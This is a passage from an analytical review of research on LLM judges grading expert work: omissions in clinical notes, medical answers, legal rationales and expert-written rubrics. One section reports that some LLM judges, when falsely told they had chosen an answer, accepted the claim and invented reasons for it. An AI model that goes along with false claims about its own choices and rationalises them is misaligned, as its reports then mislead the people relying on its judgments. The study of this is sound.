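Changing the wording of the judge's prompt improved detection modestly. The researchers' company, Composo, uses a judge whose prompt said that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that exclusion didn't help, but then adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised the share of omissions detected from 13% to 26%. False alarms stayed at 12% of clean notes.

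The researchers also used GEPA, which has a language model read the judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt, then keeps the versions that score better. One new prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the cases used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on new cases. Another gained 0.4 points on new cases, far less than the normal variation between runs.

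An earlier search had found a more promising prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The prompt did badly at first, but the judge had to answer without reasoning and within 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which is hardly enough to list and check many facts.

### List the facts, then check each one

Fox and colleagues also built a procedure that does this in separate steps:

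1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model call drops facts that are unsupported or duplicated, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it. Another call looks again at any fact that seems to be absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

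The procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions rated critical in the benchmark. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

The last step affects how many omissions the method catches. Flagging notes that cover a low share of the facts, a more usual approach, works less well because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the share. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes held back for testing, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate. Both used the same verdicts on the individual facts.

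The list alone isn't enough either. When the researchers gave a single-prompt judge a finished list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on the held-back notes rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler form of the procedure, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. About 30% of the gain came from having the list, and the rest came from judging each fact separately.

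The promising prompt from the earlier search also improved once the judge had room to reason. Flagging every note that scored below a perfect 10 caught 36.9% of the omissions, with 6.2% false alarms. The prompt cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the full procedure, but it produced only a score, which doesn't show the doctor what to look for.

Fox and colleagues treat this prompt as independent support for listing facts first, but an ordinary prompt with the same reasoning budget did equally well in paired discrimination (0.670, compared with 0.669), which weakens that support. The researchers didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would also work with a rule for single notes. The reasoning may have helped more than the instruction to make a list, so the step-by-step procedure is better evidence for listing.

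That procedure is poor at detecting commissions, which are invented statements. Ranking notes by how many facts they cover gave a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on these errors, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the real facts. A developer would need a second judge to look for false statements.

Neither method could detect the removal of a fact that the note restates elsewhere. The step-by-step procedure flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as one would expect from its false-alarm rate. The fact is still in such a note, but in 55 of the 61 such cases that Fox and colleagues built, it was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the examination section would miss it, while one who reads the whole note would probably find it. These omissions are therefore the least harmful in the set, and failing to flag one is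 less serious than failing to flag an allergy that the note never mentions.

### Reasoning, newer models and other limits

The eight judges ran without reasoning and gave short answers. The researchers chose these settings because companies often run judges cheaply. A high reasoning budget raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 with the ordinary completeness prompt, but only from 0.635 to 0.649 with a carefully handwritten prompt containing eight worked examples. Reasoning also made the judges better at detecting commissions, so the gap between omissions and commissions didn't close. Performance on restated facts stayed at chance.

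The choice of model made a bigger difference on single notes. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same prompts as two of the eight GPT judges. With the better prompt, its paired discrimination was 0.683 on omissions, still far below its 0.961 on commissions. But it flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the clean ones, a gap that none of the GPT judges came close to matching.

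| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT model, one prompt, best scoring version | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT model, one prompt, yes or no on completeness, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT model, facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT model, one prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one ordinary prompt, flag scores of 7 or less | 19.9% | 2.1% |
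| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same prompt, flag anything below 10 | 44.9% | 9.6% |

In the last row, a stronger model with an ordinary prompt catches more omissions than either remedy did with the weaker model, but it also raises more false alarms. The researchers chose the threshold for that row after seeing the scores, so it might do worse on new notes. Gemini also had to use at least a little reasoning, which the GPT model didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Even so, the table is a good reason not to assume that the strongest models of late 2026 would do as badly as the eight GPT judges. They may still catch commissions more easily than omissions, since both model families did.

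The step-by-step procedure may also do well partly because it resembles the way the researchers built the test. Both list facts from the transcript, so the procedure may look for the same facts the researchers would. Fox and colleagues answer that a simpler fact-checking method, with its own prompts, did about as well at telling the twins apart. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the procedure and the best single-prompt judge disagreed, including one that didn't mention an allergy to clindamycin (an antibiotic). The physician sided with the procedure every time, but is one of the paper's authors, and the company sells evaluation tools. The company has released the prompts and test notes, so others can repeat the comparison.

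No outside clinician has confirmed that a good note must contain the deleted facts. The planted notes are also tidier than real ones, and the thresholds didn't carry over to notes from products in use.

### What people notice

Fox and colleagues didn't ask doctors to read the same notes, so a comparison with people has to rely on other studies. The closest is by Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

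Physicians didn't find omissions much harder to catch than false statements, but they missed most of both. The simplest of the eight GPT judges flagged 84% of the notes with an added or altered fact. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but automated judges may do worse on omissions as much because they are good at catching false statements as because they are especially bad at noticing missing facts.

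People do better when they can see the source. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that marks possible omissions and invented statements in medical summaries. In a small study of 75 reviews, clinicians without the tool found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, they found 60.3% themselves, and the share covered during the review rose to 79.0%, apparently because the tool had marked others that the clinicians missed. Reviews took no longer with the tool.

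Some omissions are easier to spot, such as missing words, which the rest of the sentence often reveals. When Hui Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve readers on radiology reports with missing words, the readers caught 62% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-writing, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for human reviewers because they have to recognise something that isn't there. This is compatible with Biro and colleagues' finding that physicians were poor at spotting omissions, but those physicians were no better at spotting errors.

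The best methods in the clinical-note experiment caught 25 to 37% of omissions, about the same share as the physicians who reviewed messages and a smaller share than the clinicians who had the source. But Fox and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for the human readers, and a reader can catch more omissions just by objecting more often.

These figures also matter for studies that treat a clinician's labels as the truth. If a clinician finds only half of the omissions, a judge that correctly reports one the clinician missed will appear wrong.

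### Which absences matter

A useful note leaves out most of what people said in the consultation, so to judge an omission, a reader has to know both that a fact is absent and that it should have been there. When Fox and colleagues let their procedure flag missing "supporting" facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

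Automated judges agree little about which facts are important unless they have guidance. When two recent models graded the same clinical details as critical, supporting or peripheral, their kappa was only 0.18. With a written guide, two models from different companies reached 0.66 on a larger set. The physician author then reviewed ten facts that the procedure had treated as critical. The physician agreed that one was critical on a first, blind reading, and that six were after a second look with more context. The physician considered all ten clinically relevant and disagreed only about how important they were.

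Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, treat judging importance as a skill that a model can learn from clinicians' past work. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a short account of the stay. The researchers took 5,000 hospital stays and had a language model label which sentences from the patient's full record the doctor had included in that account. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels. For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 sentences a doctor would most likely include, and an LLM judge checks whether the AI-written summary covers them.

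Two clinicians tested the result on 25 AI-written summaries. For each summary, they reviewed the ten most important omissions that OmitEHR proposed and ten from a similar system in which GPT-5 mini rated the importance of each sentence.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5 mini rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed omissions | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 | 17 |
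| Agreement between the clinicians | 72% (kappa 0.43) | 74% (kappa 0.18) |

Deciding which facts were important was harder than checking whether the summary covered them. The systems used the same judge to check coverage, so they differed only in how they decided what was important. When clinicians rejected a proposal from OmitEHR, they also objected far more often that the fact was unimportant than that the summary already contained it.

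The clinicians also found it hard to judge whether an absent fact mattered. They often disagreed (kappa 0.43), even though they had the same records. They agreed slightly more often about the other system's proposals, but their kappa was lower because they both rejected most of them, which made agreement by chance more likely.

OmitEHR is an encouraging example of a model learning from experts without being given explicit rules. The model learned what belongs in a summary from what doctors had included. But if doctors regularly leave out something important, the model will also learn that it doesn't belong.

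The study has other limits. Nobody read the full records to find omissions that both systems had missed, so it's unclear what share of all omissions OmitEHR catches. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation with each proposal, which may have influenced them. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled, GPT-5 mini predicted what a doctor's summary would reflect about as well as OmitEHR did, though OmitEHR was better at predicting which facts the summary would state directly. OmitEHR's advantage in the review of 25 summaries is therefore promising, but it would be more convincing if repeated with more patients and clinicians.

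### Omissions that no source reveals

In all of these experiments with automated judges, the missing fact was in the material the judge received, such as a transcript, a patient's record or the original poem, so a judge that works through the source carefully enough can find it. But experts also notice when a fact is missing from the source itself. If a doctor never asks about allergies, a note that leaves them out is still consistent with the transcript. Fox and colleagues deliberately measured only whether facts in the transcript reach the note, which is easier to test than whether the note is good enough for a clinician.

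Listing facts first can solve this problem only if the list comes from somewhere else. An expert can write it, as the attorneys did for *Legal Research Bench*, or a model can try to produce it from its own knowledge of the field. To test the model's knowledge, researchers would have to delete a fact that nothing else in the prompt reveals. The physicians who reviewed messages to patients probably came closest to this test, because they worked without the source document. They missed most of the omissions.

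Law would be a good field for this kind of experiment. One could take a sound memo, delete the later decision that changed the rule, and give the judge only the client's question and the shortened memo. None of the legal studies described earlier did this. Most of their judges had a model answer or a list of points, so they could find a missing authority by comparison. Even that can take expertise, as the overly lenient judge in the Korean study showed.

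In software, the closest experiment is the part of *AbsenceBench* that used GitHub pull requests. Fu and colleagues took code changes with 10 to 200 added or deleted lines and removed some of those lines. No model scored above 40.0, well below the best scores on poems and numbers. But the models also had the complete change, so this tested careful comparison, which programmers can do with ordinary tools, rather than knowledge of what the code needed.

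To test programming knowledge, researchers could remove something necessary, such as the check that a user has permission to download a file, and show the judge only the resulting code and the rest of the project. The judge could work out some omissions from the project itself, which may perform the same check elsewhere, but others depend on a rule that only the maintainers know. Human reviewers of AI instruction files pointed out missing items far more often than AI reviewers did, which is some reason to expect a gap between human and AI judges on this test. However, those reviewers chose what to comment on. A planted omission would show whether AI reviewers fail to notice missing items or notice them without mentioning them.

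## Comparing the reasons experts and judges give

An expert and an automated judge can reject the same answer for different faults. Researchers know what the fault is if they planted it, but with ordinary answers they have to ask both for their reasons and compare them.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) did this for AI answers to patients' medical questions. They called an answer incomplete if it left out information a patient needs to make a safe decision or get care in time.

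### Two datasets, three rubrics, three judges

For the first dataset, MedExpert, practising clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and five language models answered each one. The clinicians listed what each of the 540 answers left out and rated how much harm each omission could do. An answer counted as complete if it had no omissions or only mild ones, and 34% of the answers were incomplete.

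The second dataset was 1,281 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, each with an "ideal" answer supplied by the benchmark. Clinicians had written criteria for each question but hadn't marked the answers, so GPT-4.1 checked each answer against the criteria. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of them. By this standard, 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete.

Three models served as judges: Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a Llama model with further medical training) and GPT-5 Mini. Each used three rubrics: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist written for each question. The researchers also tried versions of the two scales with worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions.

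The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. The HealthBench range excludes the checklist, where the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93 because the judges applied the same criteria that GPT-4.1 had used to produce the labels. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90 to 92% of all answers, so picking answers at random would have worked about as well.

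Using the three-point scale, Llama caught 4% of incomplete HealthBench answers without worked examples and 47% with them. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to judges becoming stricter rather than better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Llama's AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63, so strictness doesn't fully explain its gain. But GPT-5 Mini's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 when the examples were added, so they didn't reliably help.

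### The same verdict for different reasons

The researchers then had GPT-5 Mini compare the clinician's reasons with the judge's. In the 8,725 cases where both had called an answer incomplete, the judge named all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns 24.6% of the time, some of them 45.2% of the time and none 30.2% of the time. Additional concerns did not count against the judge.

One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. In the judge's comments, the problem was that the answer didn't say when to stop exercising and get help, for instance because of painful contractions, or which conditions make weightlifting unsafe, such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Their scores were similar, 50% and 60%. A developer who used the judge's comments to improve the answer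 would have added the warnings about contractions and preeclampsia but not the one the clinician wanted.

The judge's points were sensible, and another clinician might have raised them. But its warnings would apply to almost any question about exercise in pregnancy, while the clinician had considered what could go wrong with this particular exercise.

Where the verdicts differed, GPT-5 Mini sorted the judges' errors into types. When a judge rejected an answer the clinician had accepted, the usual error was objecting to a gap the clinician considered non-essential. This accounted for 50 to 81% of these cases, depending on the rubric, and was most common with the checklist. Other judges demanded specialist detail that a patient wouldn't need, or wanted emergency warnings in answers to routine questions.

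Judges more often made the opposite error, accepting an answer that the clinician had rejected. This happened in 8,759 cases, and in 49 to 77% of them, depending on the rubric, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. In others, the judge noticed the gap but underrated its severity, or accepted a general "consult your doctor" as sufficient. Worked examples reduced the share of complete misses on the three-point scale from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share of underrated gaps rose by 27.3 percentage points. The examples helped the judges find gaps but not decide how serious they were. OmitEHR reports the same difficulty with hospital summaries, where it was harder to judge whether missing information was important than whether it was missing.

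### How far to trust the overlap figures

In about 70% of the cases that both the judge and the clinician marked "incomplete", the judge named at least one of the clinician's concerns. These figures don't support as strong a claim as DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that most of the shared verdicts were coincidental. The rate of full agreement, 24.6%, is low partly because the judge had to find nearly everything on the clinician's list.

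The clinicians' reasons are also mostly indirect. In HealthBench, clinicians wrote criteria in advance and never commented on these answers, so their "reasons" must have come from those criteria, presumably the ones that GPT-4.1 marked as unmet. The judges' detection rates imply that about 85% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts came from HealthBench. The 24.6% therefore mostly compares a judge's explanation with clinician-written criteria that another model marked as unmet.

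The researchers say they left the checklist on HealthBench out of this comparison too, but their counts suggest they included it. Three judges with five prompts each would give 27,315 verdicts on the 1,821 answers, and the comparison covers 27,135. If the checklist was included, it supplied about 30% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts. Judges using the checklist had the clinicians' own criteria, so the overlap was probably even lower with the other prompts.

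GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons and was also one of the judges. The researchers gave it a few hand-sorted examples, but a model that confuses two clinical concerns when judging an answer may confuse them again when comparing explanations.

The study's most serious gap is the lack of a human baseline. Two clinicians might also name different omissions in the same answer, and without knowing how often they do, we can't tell whether 24.6% is unusually low. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, gives some reason to expect disagreement. Three human annotators scored how comprehensive a model's legal reasoning was, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.09. Three LLM judges agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.41, but each correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the judges share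 a pattern of their own. They may be right, but the average of three such inconsistent scores is a poor standard, and even an excellent judge might have correlated weakly with it.

### What experts mention and judges don't

An older study shows what the experts' explanations can contain. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 64% of the time and with the psychologists' 60% of the time. When the prompt told it to act as an expert in the field, agreement rose to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

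These figures are now mainly of historical interest. All of the judge's percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on 25 questions, and the gain from the expert role is one question in each field. Without that role, GPT-4 agreed with laypeople on 80% of the questions in both fields, four or five more questions than it agreed on with the experts.

The written reasons are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. Another preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. A dietitian liked an answer because it said "milk", which was more accurate than "dairy". The experts drew on facts about clients and food that weren't in the answers.

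GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated points from the question or the answers. They often treated the more detailed answer as clearer, and they didn't mention harmful advice that the experts objected to. But the researchers had requested only two or three sentences, so GPT-4 may have detected more than it wrote.

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with newer judges. The best evidence on them comes from *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* by Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026). The researchers turned multiple-choice questions from Polish medical exams into open questions and had four language models answer them. Six medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all given the official answers, judged whether the models' answers were correct. On 743 answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a kappa of 0.649 with the experts and accepted 270, while the experts accepted 220. The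 experts' agreement with one another was 0.921 on a set of control questions, after the researchers excluded one outlier.

A senior physician then examined 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous view of seven other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The physician dropped three cases because the official answer was out of date, and looked for recurring features in the other 71. In every case in the table, the judges took the opposite view from the expert. An answer can appear in more than one row.

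| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert accepted | Expert rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary extra content with an error in it | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Valid answer to another reading of the question | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Medical terms that don't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Real medical terms with the wrong meaning | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Misspelt or wrongly written medical terms | 10 | 1 | 9 |

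The experts read the whole answer as a piece of medical writing, while the judges mostly checked whether it contained the expected information. The judges tended to accept answers that did, even when there was a serious error elsewhere. They usually rejected answers that lacked the information, even when the answer was a reasonable response to the question as worded. Removing the multiple-choice options had made some questions ambiguous.

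The invented terms, some of which mixed Polish with Latin or English, illustrate a domain norm. The judges usually accepted them if the intended meaning was clear. A physician takes a nonexistent term as a sign that the writer doesn't know the field, and so trusts the rest of the answer less. Language models are very good at working out what a garbled phrase means, which is useful in most tasks but may make them too forgiving here.

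Lasik and colleagues think that more explicit instructions could remove some of these differences. That seems plausible for spelling and terminology, since anyone can write a rule against invented terms. The counts are rough because the experts left only occasional comments, and the physician had to infer many of their reasons from the answers. The outlier also supplied 28 of the 71 cases. Without them, the number of answers that addressed another reading of the question falls from 20 to 7, although the experts still accepted all 7.

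### Grounds that a lawyer can't use

An automated judge's explanation is text that a model wrote about its verdict. Some researchers instead look for the parts of the input that a model's prediction depends on. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this with LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text that they had trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The model did reasonably well, with an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1.

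Two methods extracted the passages that seemed to matter most to the prediction. MaRC searches for a short selection of text that produces the same prediction on its own and changes it when removed. ISR scores the importance of words in several ways and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most. In ten cases where the court had found a violation, a legal expert also marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert saw only the selected passages and decided whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

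The second expert answered no to both questions for nine of the ten ISR selections and seven of the ten MaRC selections. Many of the passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs that kept the events in order, which matters in cases about the right to a fair trial. The first expert's selections were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens compared with 5,183) and were sufficient far more often.

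A model can therefore predict legal outcomes fairly well from text that a lawyer can't recognise as a reason. But LEGAL-BERT is a classifier, much smaller than any current LLM judge, and it writes no explanations. It's also uncertain whether it relied on the fragments. MaRC did best on the researchers' main tests of this, but neither method did better on a different test.

Namazov and colleagues also asked three older open models to assess the same selections. The highest agreement was a kappa of 0.40, between Llama 3.1-70B and the second expert, on whether the passages were sufficient. With only 30 selections and one expert, the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71.

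### Reasons made up afterwards

All of these comparisons except the one with LEGAL-BERT assume that a stated reason reflects what produced the verdict. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. *Aligning to Illusions* by Wu (2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. They described differences in quality that didn't exist.

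Wu tested whether this happens when people label AI outputs. Fifty laypeople chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus. The participant then praised the switched answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". Explanations for switched answers were as long as explanations for real choices and took as much time to write.

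Experts might notice switches more often than these participants, who were reading unfamiliar text and could no longer see the two answers side by side. Wu cites earlier work in which people detected 33 to 50% of switches when the topic was their own moral or political views, and a physician may hold equally firm views about a dangerous drug interaction. But nobody in this experiment was an expert, so it did not test this.

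Models have a similar problem. Wu told fifteen LLM judges that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and asked them to explain why. Nine nearly always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33% of cases. When the judges had first given only a choice, without reasoning, four accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still nearly always objected. The judges were also more likely to accept the claim when their first preference had been weak.

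In the study of dietitians and psychologists, the researchers had both GPT-4 and the human experts choose an answer before explaining why. For GPT-4, the researchers treated the answer it gave the higher probability as its choice, then asked it why that answer was better.

In *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve automated judges write a rationale before each verdict. This didn't consistently bring their verdicts closer to those of human annotators, who weren't specialists in any field. The judges could also write rationales supporting verdicts that the annotators disagreed with, so a convincing rationale is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

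A mismatch of reasons is weak evidence too that the clinician and the judge noticed different things. The clinician who mentioned falling weights may have known that the answer lacked warnings about contractions, but written down only the more vivid point. The judge may have detected the danger of falling weights but listed more standard concerns. A judge can also name the same omission as a clinician without having relied on it, because such omissions are common.

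This objection weakens some findings more than others. When a judge passes an answer that a clinician rejected, and its explanation never mentions the clinician's concern, both the verdict and the explanation suggest that the judge missed the problem. The judge may have detected the problem and passed the answer anyway, but such cases are still better evidence of missing knowledge than the 30.2% of shared verdicts with unrelated reasons. The Polish disagreements have the same advantage because the verdicts differed.

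The stated reasons also matter when a developer uses a judge's comments to rewrite answers or train a model. The comments then determine what changes, even if they had nothing to do with the judge's score.

### What experts leave unsaid

Written explanations, like interviews, are a poor way to find tacit judgment. Most of the dietitians' and psychologists' remarks were things anyone could have added to a judge's prompt, such as a warning against diagnosing people from vague symptoms. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which the experts hadn't stated because nobody had asked.

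The team that built a chatbot for teachers, described earlier, had trouble getting even that much. Szymanski and colleagues, who followed the team, report that it first wanted to record real consultations between teaching experts and university staff, but gave up the idea because recording would have changed the conversations and could have damaged trust. Instead, 18 experts typed replies to a simulated teacher, producing more than 130 dialogues. One expert described handing over "all my tips and tricks", but the researchers found that short written replies to repetitive questions didn't capture the experts' deeper reasoning.

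The team also showed experts the scores an LLM judge had given the chatbot's answers. The experts disagreed with some of the scores and tried to reword the criteria, but they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether a change had helped, so they made only small edits. One said it took time to connect the criteria with their work experience. Experts often discover their criteria only while grading, and these experts had little opportunity to do so.

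Szymanski and colleagues recommend think-aloud sessions, in which experts say what they are thinking as they work. These would record reasons before the expert has a verdict to defend, and might catch doubts that the expert leaves out of the written comment. Think-aloud studies of people who label AI outputs are hard to find. The ethnography covers a single university team, so other teams may do better.

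Researchers can also infer experts' knowledge from what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of advice on how to respond to a child's mistake in mathematics. One came from earlier interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the other after reading 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake.

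The researchers gave each set of advice to about 90 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, who then wrote their own replies. On a scale of 0 to 10, the advice GPT-4o had inferred brought their replies about half a point closer to the experts' than the advice from the interviews did. Cho and colleagues see this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and it rated those it wrote using its own advice above the real experts' replies. This may reflect a bias toward its own style. As a check, the researchers had experienced tutors rate 40 replies, and the tutors largely agreed with one another. The novices' gain was clear only for how caring the replies were. For usefulness, the two sets of advice didn't differ significantly.

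GPT-4o's additional advice, to acknowledge the student's effort and end with encouragement, wasn't hard to put into words either. The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but as one option in a long list. They could evidently state the advice, but they didn't convey how much it mattered. That is a loss for anyone who builds a judge from interviews, though a smaller one than Polanyi's claim would suggest.

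### Tests that don't depend on stated reasons

Researchers could test whether a stated reason explains a low score by fixing the fault it names and having the answer rated again. For the pregnancy answer, they could add the missing warning about falling weights and show the result to clinicians who haven't seen the original. Another group would see the answer with an equally long addition that no rater had asked for. If the missing warning caused the low score, the first version should score higher than the second. Running the same test on an automated judge would show whether it responds to the same gaps as the clinicians, regardless of the reasons each gives. This reverses the planted-omission test, using a fault that a rater has already identified in a real answer.

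This still tests only reasons that someone has stated. To find tacit judgment, researchers would need a result that the stated criteria can't explain. They could ask experts for an overall verdict on each output, a score on every criterion the experts can name, and a written reason. Later, they would check the outcome, such as whether a patient had to return to hospital or a software project had to undo a change. If the overall verdict predicted the outcome better than the scores and written reasons did on their own, the experts would have been using something they hadn't written down.

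A further step would separate knowledge the experts simply left out from knowledge they find hard to put into words. An interviewer could ask them what they had noticed in the cases where the verdict was right but the criteria were wrong. If new criteria from these interviews predicted the outcomes of new cases as well as the experts' verdicts did, the experts had only left the knowledge out. An LLM judge could also rate the same outputs without criteria. If its verdicts improved the prediction as much as the experts' did, it would have some equivalent of their judgment, even if neither could explain it.

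The main practical difficulty is that expert verdicts usually affect outcomes. If a maintainer rejects a patch, nobody learns whether it would have broken anything, and a doctor who distrusts an answer won't follow it. Researchers would therefore need verdicts that nobody acts on. For instance, maintainers from other projects could review changes that were merged a year ago, without being told which ones later caused problems.

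## Writing expert knowledge down as rubrics

Rubrics are meant to let experts write down their criteria once and leave the grading to an automated judge. This works only if the judge applies the criteria much as the expert would and the criteria cover most of what the expert knows. Automated judges are fairly good at applying criteria, but experts tend not to write down some of what they know.

### Judges with physicians' criteria

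OpenAI's HealthBench shows how much knowledge experts can put into a rubric. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each health question, assigning positive points for things a good answer does and negative points for harmful ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the criteria for a question from a woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgical unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 7 points for explaining that if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back in. It loses 10 for recommending techniques such as the McRoberts manoeuvre, in which helpers press the mother's thighs against her abdomen, because a woman in labour can't do this to herself.

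A judge can check both points with very little knowledge of obstetrics, because the physicians have already worked out which complications matter, what helps, and what this reader can do.

With criteria like these, automated judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria that raters mark as met and those they mark as not met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians.

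In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, marked the same answers that 11 language models gave for 250 cases. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, averaged 0.772. Both groups marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, so coin flips would have scored about 0.5. The near-even split also means that a score of 0.772 corresponds to disagreement on roughly 23% of the criteria.

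| Judge | Macro F1 with the group of 90 | Macro F1 with the group of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.1 is far larger than Qwen3-8B and almost certainly knows more medicine, but that gave it no advantage here. One would expect this if the criteria already supplied the medical knowledge and the judge only had to find it in the answer.

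GPT-5.1 was also too strict. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. These rates imply that in about four out of five disagreements, the physicians accepted something that GPT-5.1 rejected. The criteria don't specify how generously to read an answer, such as whether a hint at a follow-up appointment counts as a follow-up plan. The trained judge seems to have learned this from about 52,000 physician decisions. It agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other, perhaps because it had learned how generous a typical physician is.

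A criterion that only names a quality conveys much less. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-4-31B compare 576 pairs of answers to short patient cases. The reviewing clinicians had all reached the same overall verdict on each pair. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was 0.583 for the overall verdict and about the same for four named qualities such as clinical soundness, but only 0.311 for safety. The clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was just as low (0.306), so the word "safety" did little to make their judgments consistent either.

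### When the model writes the criteria

If applying good criteria takes so little expertise, a developer might try to do without the expert and let a model write the criteria too. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections, in which people had already marked the better answer. The pairs cover general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Nine annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction, without seeing the answers. The same judge then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the annotators' rubric.

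| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22.1 to 28.3 percentage points over the judges' own rubrics. The human rubrics also narrowed the differences between judges. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-4o mini by 17 points without a rubric and by 9 with the human one. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from the lowest score in the table to the highest.

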